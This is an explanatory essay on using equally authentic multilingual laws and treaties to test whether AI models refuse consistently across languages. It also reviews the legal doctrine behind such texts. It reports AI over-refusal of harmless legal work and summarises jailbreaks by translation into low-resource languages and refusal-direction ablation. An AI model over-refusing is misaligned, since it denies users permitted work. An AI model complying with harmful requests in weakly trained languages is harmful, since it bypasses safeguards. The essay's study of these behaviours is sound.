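# Using equally authoritative multilingual legal texts to test whether AI models refuse and comply consistently across languages

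## What is being tested, and why legal texts were thought of

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude comply with most requests and refuse the rest. Whether a model complies can depend on the language of the request. For example, it may summarise a document in German but refuse to summarise the same document in French. Measuring how often this happens requires pairs of requests that differ only in language. Laws and treaties seem to offer such pairs, because some legal systems publish a law in several languages and give every version the same legal force. No published study appears to have used such legislation itself to measure refusals. The evidence comes from similar studies, in which researchers gave models court rulings, voting booklets or scoring rules in more than one language.

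### How a chat model comes to refuse

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any prompt. Developers then teach it to refuse. In the simplest method, they train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers so that it does not learn to refuse everything. In its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that a model should follow instructions except in specific categories that require refusal or extra caution.

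A model complies when it carries out the task and refuses when it declines to, openly or not. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models handle requests that would shift power between people, counts an answer as a refusal when nothing significant in it advances the user's goal. This definition includes answers that never engage with the request, but not partial help after a warning.

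The line between refusing and complying used to be sharper. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI trained its earlier models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This was brittle. The company's o3 model answered a technical question about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, but refused a request for exactly the same information in blunter words. If rewording a question in English can change the response, translating it might too, since translation rewords everything. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward for an answer to its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, while a cautious, partly helpful one can still get a substantial reward. This complicates tests that count refusals, because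 a model may hold back more detail in one language than in another while the refusal count stays the same.

A model can err by helping with something harmful or by refusing an ordinary request. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, calls the first kind of error "overcompliant" and the second "overcautious", and treats both as damaging. Its list of overcautious mistakes includes judging a request harmful from its superficial features.

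Refusing a harmless request is usually called over-refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, describe it as a side effect of safety training, which improves a model's behaviour on harmful prompts but makes it refuse more harmless ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, examined how this happens. Harmful training requests contain a lot of harmless wording, such as "can you help me" and "create a video" in a request for a fake testimonial video, and training teaches the model to associate those phrases with refusal too. The researchers removed only the harmful parts of such requests. An "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3 refused under 4% of the resulting requests before safety training, and all of them after training on harmful examples alone. When harmless examples carried four-fifths of the weight in training,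 it still refused 71%. Heavy rewording reduced that to 45%.

These cues are wordings in a particular language, so a phrase that triggers a refusal in English may have a Swahili counterpart that never appeared in the safety training. That would fit a result in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), where GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili.

Over-refusal affects legal work because legal texts have to describe what the law forbids. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use small language models on the court's own machines to draft translations and summaries. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of violent and sexual offences in the case files routinely trigger refusals and unrequested warnings.

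### Consistency, and texts with no original

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. The relevant definition here is semantic consistency, which requires that if X and Y mean the same, then f(X) = f(Y), where f(X) is what the model does with input X. The same query in two languages should therefore get answers with the same meaning, and the model should refuse in both languages or in neither.

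The refusal gap is the difference between a model's refusal rates in two languages on matched items. A gap of zero doesn't by itself show that the model distinguishes between requests in the same way in both languages. A model that refused every request would have a gap of zero, and so would one that refused ten provisions only in German and ten others only in French. To detect the second case, a tester should also count the discordant pairs, which are the items the model refuses in one language and answers in the other.

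The hard part is getting test items that match across languages. Martorell's team wrote 768 requests in English and translated them into seven languages, and only AI assistants checked the translations. In the Swiss study, most mainstream models refused to translate some of the court passages, so the researchers used Grok-4.3, a model with weak safeguards, to produce the other language versions. If a model then refuses more often in one language than another, a critic can say that the translation caused the difference.

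Using an equally authentic text seems to answer that critic. Such a text is a law or treaty in several language versions that all have the same legal force, with none ranking as the original. EU regulations are the standard example. *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* (Van der Jeught, 2025) explains that EU law is equally authentic in 24 languages, so a Finnish trader and a Portuguese judge can each read the law itself in their own language. Suppose one article of a regulation restricts the sale of chemicals that can be used to make explosives. A tester could ask a model to summarise the Finnish version in Finnish and the Portuguese version in Portuguese, without having to translate the article.

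Many official texts in several languages lack this status. *Multilingualism and multijuralism* distinguishes strong legal multilingualism, in which all versions are equally authentic, from weak legal multilingualism, in which one text is authentic and the rest are official translations. The EU has both. The 24 language versions of a regulation are supposed to be equally authentic. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multilingualism Policy*, however, a judgment is authentic only in the language of the case, and that version takes priority when the others disagree with it. A tester who uses a judgment in 24 languages is therefore comparing one authentic text with very good translations of it.

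### The inference and its assumptions

The inference under examination is that if two texts mean the same in law and the model treats them differently, the cause must be the language.

Software engineers have used this form of argument, called metamorphic testing, for decades. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains it with squares. A tester may not know the square of some large number, but a program that gives different squares for that number and its negative has a fault. In general, if a relation R_i holds between two inputs, a relation R_o must hold between their outputs (R_i ⇒ R_o). In the legal case, R_i is "these two provisions state the same rule" and R_o is "the model refuses both or neither". No one has to label the right answer in advance.

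*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the output relation as a necessary property of a working program, so passing the test does not establish that the answers are right. Failing it can also be a false alarm. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, examined 937 of the failures by hand, and found that only about 62% of those were real faults. A common reason for the false alarms was that the change to the input had unintentionally altered its meaning. This is the best argument for using legal texts, because a legislature vouches that the two inputs mean the same thing, and the test does not have to rely on the judgment of a researcher or the output of a translation program.

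For the inference to go through, four things have to be true.

The test requires the texts to mean the same thing. The law settles this for a court by treating them as one rule, but a model receives only the words. Van der Jeught points out that people cannot rely on their own language version alone, because judges interpret a provision in the light of all the versions and its purpose, and any one version may be inaccurate. If the Finnish text of the chemicals article is harsher or vaguer than the Portuguese, the model's answers may reasonably differ because the meanings do.

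The task instruction must also be equivalent across languages. The tester has to add an instruction to each provision, such as "summarise this article for a general reader", and that instruction doesn't have official versions in 24 languages. Small changes to the prompt can affect refusals a lot. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), a lawyer framing at the start of the prompt raised refusals by the small open model Apertus from 4 to 34 out of 200 on questions about sexual topics. An instruction that sounds a little more official in French than in German could produce a refusal gap by itself.

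The tester must also detect refusals equally well in both languages. A weak model may give a useless answer because it has not understood the question. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited answers to harmful requests in which the model had not called an available tool. For the small model Qwen-2.5-3B in Lao, 22% of these answers were refusals and 78% were misunderstandings or deflections about the language, though the percentages are rough because the model produced few such answers. The *PowerBench* definition counts an answer that fails to engage as a refusal, while Wuhrmann and colleagues count only answers in which the model declines for content or ethical reasons. The same Lao answers could therefore give a very high refusal rate or a fairly low one, depending on the definition.

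Finally, the gap must exceed the model's ordinary variation. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused on one run and answered on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports running identical prompts with five random seeds, the numbers that start off the random choices. Between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and 12% to 24% flipped at temperature 1.0. Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge model, the language model that labelled the answers. Most of the prompts were ones the models steadily refused, so the rates may not carry over to legal texts. Even so, if a tester runs each provision only once per language, a few discordant pairs in a hundred are weak evidence of a gap between languages.

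If all four hold, language is the only remaining explanation for the difference. This doesn't show whether the cause is less safety training in one of the languages, weaker comprehension of it, or a trigger phrase that exists in only one language.

### Three uses of a legal text

What a difference between languages means depends on what the model has to do with the text.

A tester can give the model a legal text to summarise, translate or explain. This is the Swiss court's situation, and Wuhrmann and colleagues built 5,200 prompts of this kind from 100 passages. The model doesn't have to take a position, the text is public and the request is legitimate, so the model should comply in every language, and any refusal is an over-refusal. This gives the legal test an advantage over most metamorphic tests, because the tester knows which answer is wrong when the model complies in one language and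 refuses in another.

A text can also give a model a question to decide. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave nine models the official information on 48 Swiss referendums in the country's four national languages and told them to vote yes or no. The booklets are government texts about proposed laws, so they are related to equally authentic legislation but are not examples of it. The interesting result is whether a model votes the same way in German and in Romansh. Refusals are harder to interpret, because a model that declines to vote may be doing what its developer intended. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude by default not to share its opinions on contested political topics. Declining in one language and voting in another is still inconsistent, but it would be odd to call the refusal an over-refusal.

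The tester can also use the text as a rule, giving the model a provision and a set of facts and asking whether the facts break the rule. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, did this with rules for judging counselling conversations, each written in Korean and in English, and asked models to answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable". This method compares verdicts and hardly tests refusal. If a model gives different verdicts on two items that mean the same, at least one verdict is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

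The material is mostly harmless in all three uses. For example, a summary of an article restricting explosive chemicals does not help anyone build a bomb. The test therefore mainly detects over-refusal and inconsistent verdicts. It does not directly measure whether a model is more willing to help with harm in one language than in another, which would require harmful requests and a separate score. For this reason, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which used 190 harmful behaviours in English, Chinese and Spanish, reports refusal and unsafe compliance as different outcomes.

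The two may be connected. Martorell and colleagues found that models which often refuse one type of request tend to refuse other types often too, including requests that have nothing to do with power. This suggests that readiness to refuse is partly a general trait of a model. But they found this by comparing different models in English, and it may not hold across the languages of a single model. A model with no refusal gap on EU regulations could still give dangerous help in Swahili that it withholds in English.

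## Refusal gaps between languages, and what translation has to do with them

In 2023 Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, those with little text for a model to learn from. Deng and colleagues reported that models were also more likely to give harmful answers in such languages.

Recent measurements are more mixed, with some models showing very large refusal gaps between languages and others almost none. Models also often have a low refusal rate in a language because they could not write it, not because they helped with something harmful.

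### Languages the models barely know

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026), a native Somali speaker, translated 100 harmful prompts from two English test sets into Somali and gave both versions to four small open models. Claude Sonnet classified most of the answers as refusal, compliance or unclear, and Dahir labelled the few it declined to classify.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
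|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The refusal gaps run from 40 to 93 percentage points, and nearly all the prompts that a model refused in only one language were refused in English. Llama refused 93 prompts only in English and none only in Somali. But most of the Somali answers that weren't refusals were gibberish, off-topic or in another language. Aya's refusal rate was 78 points lower in Somali, yet it complied with only 4 harmful prompts in Somali, compared with 17 in English.

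Dahir then tried 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 16 of them, Llama and Aya to one each, and Qwen to none. Aya refused 17 of these harmless requests but only 5 of the 100 harmful ones, so harm doesn't seem to have triggered its refusals in Somali.

Where models refused less often in Indian languages, they sometimes gave harmful answers instead. In *Lost in Translation*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 280 English prompts into five of these languages, had fluent students correct the translations, and tested three models. On average, the models refused 39% of the prompts in English, 44% in Hindi and 21% in Kannada. Harmful answers rose from about 5% in English to 21% in Kannada. The researchers also argue that answers that are neither refusals nor harmful point to a safety breakdown outside English, because they are far less common in English.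 Their own averages contradict this, since such answers make up 56% of the total in English, 56% in Gujarati and 50% in Hindi.

### Languages the models know well

EU law is the obvious source of equally authentic text, so gaps between European languages matter more for the legal test than gaps in Somali. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset with 1,400 harmful test prompts in each of 12 European languages. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer 0.6% of the time in English and 0.7% in German, but 13% in Czech, 34% in Slovenian and 35% in Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter version did much better in Slovenian (7.4%) and Latvian (5.6%) and slightly better in German (0.4%), but worse in English (3.3%).

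The items in RefusEU don't match across languages, however. Models wrote the prompts separately in each language, and only the type of crime and the style of attack were the same, so the Slovenian prompts may simply have been better attacks.

The team also took versions of both Llama models from which others had removed the refusal behaviour, and retrained them to refuse using different mixtures of languages. They conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The larger model's results support this. It gave harmful answers to 9.1% of prompts in the six lower-resource languages after English-only training and to 0.8% after training in all 12 languages, although the 12-language training set was also 12 times as large. The smaller model did worse after training in all 12 languages, giving harmful answers to 6.0% of these prompts, compared with 3.3% after English-only training. However,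 after English-only training it often stopped answering in the user's language.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, in which public bodies from eight countries and the EU tried two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Native speakers checked or wrote the translations, and human graders judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. The main results come from a single run per language, so the smaller differences may be noise.

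The Canadian team's Cantonese results show that models can be inconsistent across languages even when the overall gap is about zero. Some prompts got an unacceptable answer only in Cantonese, and about as many got one only in English, so the overall rates were about equal.

Newer open models don't follow one pattern either. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 gave harmful answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translated prompts. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, while Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 1% in both. The translated prompts also named different dangerous substances, targets and other details, so translation was not the only change. Still, one could not have predicted these results from the English scores alone.

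Overall figures can't show whether the strongest closed models have refusal gaps between languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 reliably gives harmless answers to harmful requests and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. If most of the test prompts behind such a figure are in English, many mistakes in Latvian would barely change it. The developer Cohere compared languages directly in *Command A* (2025), its report on the model of that name, using the same safety prompts in nine languages. In five of them, including German and Arabic, no competing model was safer than Command A without also refusing more harmless requests.

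### A shared mechanism for refusing

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, can partly explain these gaps. A model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so the difference between two points has a direction.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for the direction that leads to refusal. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through a model, recorded the activations at one layer near the end of each prompt, and averaged each group. Subtracting the averages gives the refusal direction:

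r = v_harmful − v_harmless

This alone would only show that the two groups differ. To find out whether the model uses the difference, the researchers deleted it. They replaced each activation x with

x′ = x − r̂ r̂ᵀx

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The formula removes the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest alone. If the model stops refusing afterwards, refusal depended on that direction.

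They used Google Translate to put English prompts into 13 other languages. Deleting the direction they had found in English made models comply with far more harmful prompts across the tested languages. Deleting directions found in German, Chinese or Thai also worked, raising compliance to nearly 90% or more in every language where the model had previously refused reliably. Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. For example, it reduced Gemma 2's compliance with harmful prompts in Yoruba, a West African language, from 58% to 28%.

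So the models seem to have one refusal mechanism that serves many languages. Yet before this tampering, Llama 3.1 complied with 2% of the harmful prompts in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues argue that the mechanism is present but doesn't always get a clear signal. In English, harmful and harmless prompts form two distinct clusters of activations. In other languages the clusters lie closer together, and the harmful prompts that the model complies with fall between them.

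They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt this is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the prompt's average distance to others in its own group and b is its average distance to prompts in the other group. A score near 1 means clean separation and a score near 0 means overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Gemma's scores differed little, at 0.31 in English, 0.29 in German and 0.28 in Chinese.

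If this account is right, a harmless legal text that mentions explosives could also trigger a refusal where the clusters overlap, because it could land close enough to the harmful prompts. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers measured compliance only on harmful prompts.

A tester also can't use the score to predict which languages have a refusal gap. Llama's score for Yoruba is 0.32, better than its score for German, but the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers' explanation, which may be right, is that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

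Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, dispute that the mechanism is universal. They computed the same kind of direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English direction each one kept:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

An identical direction would score 100%. In the Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was below 10% for nearly every language and often negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at 27%.

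The two results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful prompts that a model was not inclined to refuse in a given language before computing the direction. Oppong's team did not filter their harmful prompts this way before averaging over them. A model could therefore have a single refusal mechanism that harmful prompts in Twi rarely activate. Wang's study is the better guide for the legal test because its 14 languages include German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Polish, all official EU languages.

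### Is it the language or the translation?

Apart from RefusEU, all of these comparisons rely on translating English prompts. Testers have little choice, because most safety datasets are only in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which this was true of 113 out of 144. Even Cohere's nine-language comparison started from English prompts, which annotators corrected after machine translation.

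A bad translation can create a refusal gap. The Canadian team in the government exercise found that machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy correction. An accurate translation can also create a gap if it changes how harmful the request is. One prompt in that exercise involved the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The graders judged answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer described a violation.

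Dahir points out a subtler problem, which is that models may have been trained on the well-known English test prompts but almost certainly not on the Somali versions. The English refusals may be partly memorised. This should be less of a problem with equally authentic texts, because the EU publishes its regulations in all 24 languages.

Refusal rates can also depend on which part of a prompt the tester translates. Zhou and colleagues split harmful prompts into the request ("write a script") and the harmful content, and translated one or the other. Moving the Spanish from one part to the other changed the refusal rate by 13.7 points for Mistral Small 4, but by under 2 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Prompts in a legal test can be split similarly, into the task instruction and the provision.

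Oppong and colleagues tested how much the translation matters with LoDNA, their dataset in the four African languages. Native speakers corrected a Google translation of each harmful prompt, then wrote a localised version with the same intent but local phrasing and references. The average probability that a model would produce a stock refusal was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. Localising the prompts therefore did not restore the refusals, as it should have if stilted translation were keeping the models from detecting the harm.

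This is decent evidence that natural wording can't make up for a model's very poor grasp of a language, but weaker evidence about anything else. The models often produced garbled text in these languages, and the measure detects only standard phrases such as "I'm sorry". The models' internal representations of literal and localised prompts also looked almost identical, but this is partly because the method subtracts the same average of safe prompts from both.

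In more capable models, wording makes a visible difference. Neuwinger and colleagues wrote their prompts by removing the dangerous words from an English request, translating the rest, and filling in the blanks in the new language, partly because models tend to refuse to translate a whole harmful request. They then added a local reference, such as an organisation or event from that culture, to some prompts. Adding these references lowered the average rate of harmful answers in seven of eight models.

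For Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, localising the prompts rather than only translating them reversed the gap. The model gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the English originals, 13.0% of the translated prompts and 6.0% of the localised ones. A tester using only the translations would report that the model is less safe outside English, while one using only the localised prompts would report that it is safer. The localised set covers fewer prompts, which may account for some of this, and the reversal didn't recur on the team's second test set. Still, a gap of a few points can depend on how the prompts are phrased.

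### Official wording against machine translation

The legal proposal assumes that official wording is better test material than a machine translation. The closest direct check of this assumption uses a political questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models on the Political Compass, a list of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. The models responded to each statement four times in English, Spanish and French, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The study used the official version in each language, then repeated the test with Spanish and French machine translations from DeepL.

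DeepL worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently from the official version, but the models' answers were mostly the same. For nearly every model, average answers to the official and machine-translated statements had a correlation of between 0.93 and 0.97. The one clear exception was GPT-3.5 in French, at 0.83.

The broad differences between languages also persisted with the machine translations. With the official texts, 13 shifts between languages were robust, meaning they didn't depend on a handful of statements. Twelve of them stayed robust and kept their sign with the machine translations. The other, for Mistral Large in Spanish, shrank from 1.7 points to 1.2 and was no longer robust.

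Individual results were less stable. Six shifts were robust only with the machine translations. On the economic axis, Qwen-2.5 was 0.3 points further left in Spanish than in French with the official texts, a difference too small to count as a shift. With the machine translations, it was 1.1 points further right in Spanish, so a researcher who had used only DeepL would have reported a clear difference between the two languages.

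The researchers also checked the official Spanish version for statements whose meaning had changed, and flagged ten. Excluding them did not change the direction of any robust shift between Spanish and English, so the discrepancies did not cause these shifts.

Rewording mattered more than the choice between official and machine translation. The team paraphrased all three versions by translating them into German and back. This eliminated GPT-3.5's shift on the economic axis, where it had been 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English. Four of the five models were robustly further left in Spanish with the paraphrases, compared with only Mistral Large with the official wording. Even within English, paraphrasing moved four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points on the economic axis, as much as many of the shifts between languages. The researchers ran the original and paraphrased versions in separate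 sessions, so they don't attribute this shift entirely to wording.

### How much official texts could add

Official texts would add little to the evidence for very large gaps. A native speaker's translation seems unlikely to produce a 93-point difference between English and Somali, and the control with harmless requests already points to a better explanation.

Equally authentic texts could help more when gaps are small, as testers should expect them to be between EU languages. The larger Llama model's rates of harmful answers in RefusEU's 12 languages are all between 0.4% and 7.4%. Differences of that size are easy to blame on translation, but a tester who uses equally authentic texts can at least reply that no one translated the provision for the experiment.

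Wording could still be the cause of a gap. Each official version is only one way of stating the rule in that language, and the paraphrase results suggest that another wording might give a different gap. For example, the Finnish article on explosive chemicals could contain a phrase that triggers refusals and that the Portuguese one lacks, even though both state the same law.

The Political Compass is also an imperfect substitute for equally authentic laws, because its official Spanish and French versions are translations of an English questionnaire, whereas those laws have no original version. We can't draw conclusions about refusal from the experiment, because all but one of the 3,712 responses were usable numbers. Averages on a four-point scale may also hide small effects of wording, which can be enough to make a model refuse instead of answer.

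A tester could still borrow the design by giving the model the same provision in its official version, in a machine translation from another official version, and in a paraphrase. If the refusal gap between Finnish and Portuguese appears in all three, the official drafting is probably not the cause. If it appears only with the official texts, the tester should look for the phrase responsible before attributing the gap to the language.

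Legal texts may have a bigger advantage in measuring over-refusal, because better translation can't settle whether the prompts in a translated test set are harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues made harmless versions of their harmful prompts and found over-refusal rates of between 3% and 32%, depending on the model. But safety experts who reviewed samples of the prompts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable. It is much harder to justify refusing to summarise a published law.

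## How the law makes several language versions count as one text

A court has to give a law one meaning even when the law exists in several equally authoritative language versions. Treaties, EU law and Canadian statutes each have rules for doing this. The rules show how much a legal system is committed to when it treats a Finnish text and a Portuguese text as the same law. They also exclude many texts that look official and exist in dozens of languages but are not equally authoritative in each.

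### Treaties

Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the rules for treaties with several language versions. As customary international law, these rules bind even states that never joined the Convention.

States authenticate a treaty by formally settling its final text. If they do this in several languages, all those texts have equal authority unless the treaty names one that prevails when they diverge. Treaties between two countries often have a version in each national language and a third in English that prevails if the two differ. A translation into any other language is authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. Even a good Swahili translation of a UN treaty therefore normally has no authority.

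Article 33 then presumes that the terms of a treaty have the same meaning in each authentic text, so a lawyer may work from just one. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, considered requiring interpreters to compare the texts every time but rejected the idea as too demanding, according to *Comparative Interpretation of Multilingual Law in International Courts* (Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati, 2018). Interpreters need to compare the texts when the meaning is in doubt.

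If a comparison reveals a difference, the interpreter first tries the ordinary methods in Articles 31 and 32. The interpreter starts from the usual meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and may use the drafting records as a supplement. This can resolve the difference, because a word in one language may have several senses and only one may fit the other text. In a 1989 case between the United States and Italy, for example, the International Court of Justice read the English word "interests" narrowly to match the Italian for "real rights", a kind of property right.

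If the difference remains, the interpreter must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The same court did this in *LaGrand* (2001), when deciding whether states must obey its interim orders. The French text of its founding statute suggested a duty more strongly than the English text. The court held that the orders are binding because they exist to protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment.

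Lawyers disagree about how to apply these last steps, because Article 33 doesn't define "reconciles" or specify what should prompt a comparison. *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* proposes that the interpreter first look for a meaning the texts share, then try to bring their meanings closer by modifying them slightly, and pick one text's meaning only as a last resort. In practice, according to a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 37*, which makes six texts equally authentic, courts often instead prefer whichever text is clearer or is in the language they know better. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, argues that Article 33 gives treaty interpretation only a "veneer of certainty".

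These criticisms concern disputed terms, which a tester can avoid, but the presumption of equal meaning is harder to avoid. The law treats the Chinese and Spanish texts of a treaty as one without requiring anyone to establish that they mean the same. Article 33 presumes that they do until evidence shows otherwise, so a tester who relies on it has only an assumption that the texts are equivalent.

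### EU law, from *Stauder* to *CILFIT*

The EU has no written rule like Article 33 for its own legislation, so its Court of Justice has developed the rules case by case. In *Van der Vecht* in 1967, it called for comparing language versions only in cases of doubt, which is close to the approach for treaties, but it went further in 1969.

In *Stauder* (1969), the European Court of Justice considered a European Commission decision that allowed member states to sell surplus butter at a reduced price to people on welfare, in exchange for a coupon. The German and Dutch versions required a coupon issued in the buyer's name. The French and Italian versions required only an "individualised" coupon, which could carry a number instead. Erich Stauder, who qualified through a German scheme for people disabled in the war, objected to revealing his name to the shopkeeper.

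The difference was an accident. A committee had removed a reference to the buyer's identity from the draft, and according to the Commission, whoever prepared the final German and Dutch texts overlooked the change. The Commission argued that this history was a reason to prefer the French version.

The Court reached the result the Commission wanted without ranking the French version above the others. It reasoned that a decision addressed to every member state must apply uniformly, so a court cannot read one version in isolation and must consider the author's intention and aim in light of all four. Here, the Court held, the most liberal reading should prevail if it was enough to achieve the decision's aim, since the author could not have meant to impose stricter duties in some countries than in others. The coupon therefore had to identify the buyer, but not necessarily by name. The drafting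 history only confirmed this reading.

*Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982) turned this approach into a general requirement. Under the ruling, a country's highest courts may interpret EU law themselves, instead of referring the question to the Court of Justice, if the answer is obvious and they are convinced it would be equally obvious to courts in other member states. They must also bear in mind that all the language versions are equally authentic, and that interpreting a provision "thus involves a comparison of the different language versions".

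If the language versions of a provision diverge, a court must interpret the provision by the purpose and general scheme of the law it belongs to. No version can override the rest. According to its book on multilingualism, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 1997 that this rule applies even when one version is unambiguous on its own.

The EU had seven official languages when the Court decided *CILFIT* and now has 24, so a full comparison is rarely practical. In *Consorzio* (2021) the Court accepted that a national court need not examine every version but must take account of any divergences it knows about, particularly those that the parties have pointed out and that have been verified.

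The Court has been less consistent about what it expects of ordinary people and companies. *The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (Van der Jeught, 2026) contrasts the Court's treatment of a Dutch importer and two Romanian companies, each of which had relied on a faulty version in its own language. The importer had to pay a fine, but the Romanian companies, in *On Air Media* (2025), could keep their subsidies. The Court explained that they could not be blamed for not checking other versions when nothing in the Romanian wording looked doubtful. Van der Jeught argues that people and companies should never have to compare versions.

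Under Article 33, an interpreter may rely on one text until a doubt arises, whereas EU law in principle requires the interpreter to take the meaning from all the versions together. A model given only the Finnish version of an EU regulation can still summarise it, but may not be able to apply it correctly to a set of facts, because the Finnish wording alone may not give the legally correct answer.

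### Canada and the shared meaning

Canada's equal authenticity rule developed from its Constitution Act of 1867, which requires the federal parliament and the Quebec legislature to print and publish their acts in both English and French. The Supreme Court of Canada inferred from this requirement that the two versions have equal authority. It applied the rule to Quebec's civil code in 1891 and to federal acts in 1935, and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has stated it explicitly since 1982. The rule holds even if it is clear that the legislature wrote an act in one language and translated it into the other.

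When the versions differ, Canadian courts look for a shared meaning, using a method the Supreme Court set out in *R. v. Daoust* (2004). If one version is ambiguous and the other is clear, the shared meaning is that of the clear version, as long as the ambiguous version can also be read that way. If one version is broader than the other, the shared meaning is normally the narrower one, because both versions cover it. If the two versions contradict each other, there is no shared meaning and the court uses other rules of interpretation. The court then checks whether any shared meaning fits what the legislature intended, and can reject it if it doesn't.

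*Daoust* was a money laundering case. The English version of the offence listed several ways of handling the proceeds of crime and ended with a catch-all for dealing with them in any other way. The French version had the list without the catch-all. The Court adopted the narrower French meaning, which did not cover the defendants' purchase of goods they believed to be stolen.

In *Stauder*, this method would have started instead with the named coupon. A coupon with a name on it is also an individualised coupon, so the named coupon is the narrower meaning that all four versions share. A Canadian court would probably have moved away from that meaning only at the second step, after learning that the committee had dropped the reference to identity. So two legal systems can agree that all versions are equal and still derive a single rule from them in different ways.

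### How the versions are written, and why none is the original

Since the late 1970s, Canada's Department of Justice has assigned two drafters to each federal bill, one writing in English and the other in French. They work from the same instructions and compare their texts as they go, so a problem in one version can lead to a change in the other. This method, called co-drafting, is meant to ensure that neither text is a translation of the other.

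The Swiss canton of Berne also drafts its laws in both German and French. *Multilingualism and multijuralism* says it is no coincidence that the canton people cite as the ideal has only two official languages. It is hard to imagine 24 drafters revising one another's sentences in the same way.

Van der Jeught explains that most EU acts begin as an English draft, from which translators produce the other versions under considerable time pressure. A minority begin in French (about 10% to 15% of Commission drafts, according to estimates from around 2010). Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati point out that treaties and other international legal texts also depend mostly on translation.

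The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless generally avoids calling any version the original. One reason is that if all versions have the same legal force, a judge who relied on the original would be ranking it above the others. In the Romanian subsidy case, a lower court did this when it relied on the English text as the original. The companies objected that this had no legal basis, and Van der Jeught agrees.

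There is also the practical reason that the original may be impossible to identify. An act may be drafted in French, substantially amended in English, and amended again in other languages before it becomes law. The translation scholar Cay Dollerup called this the "vanishing original".

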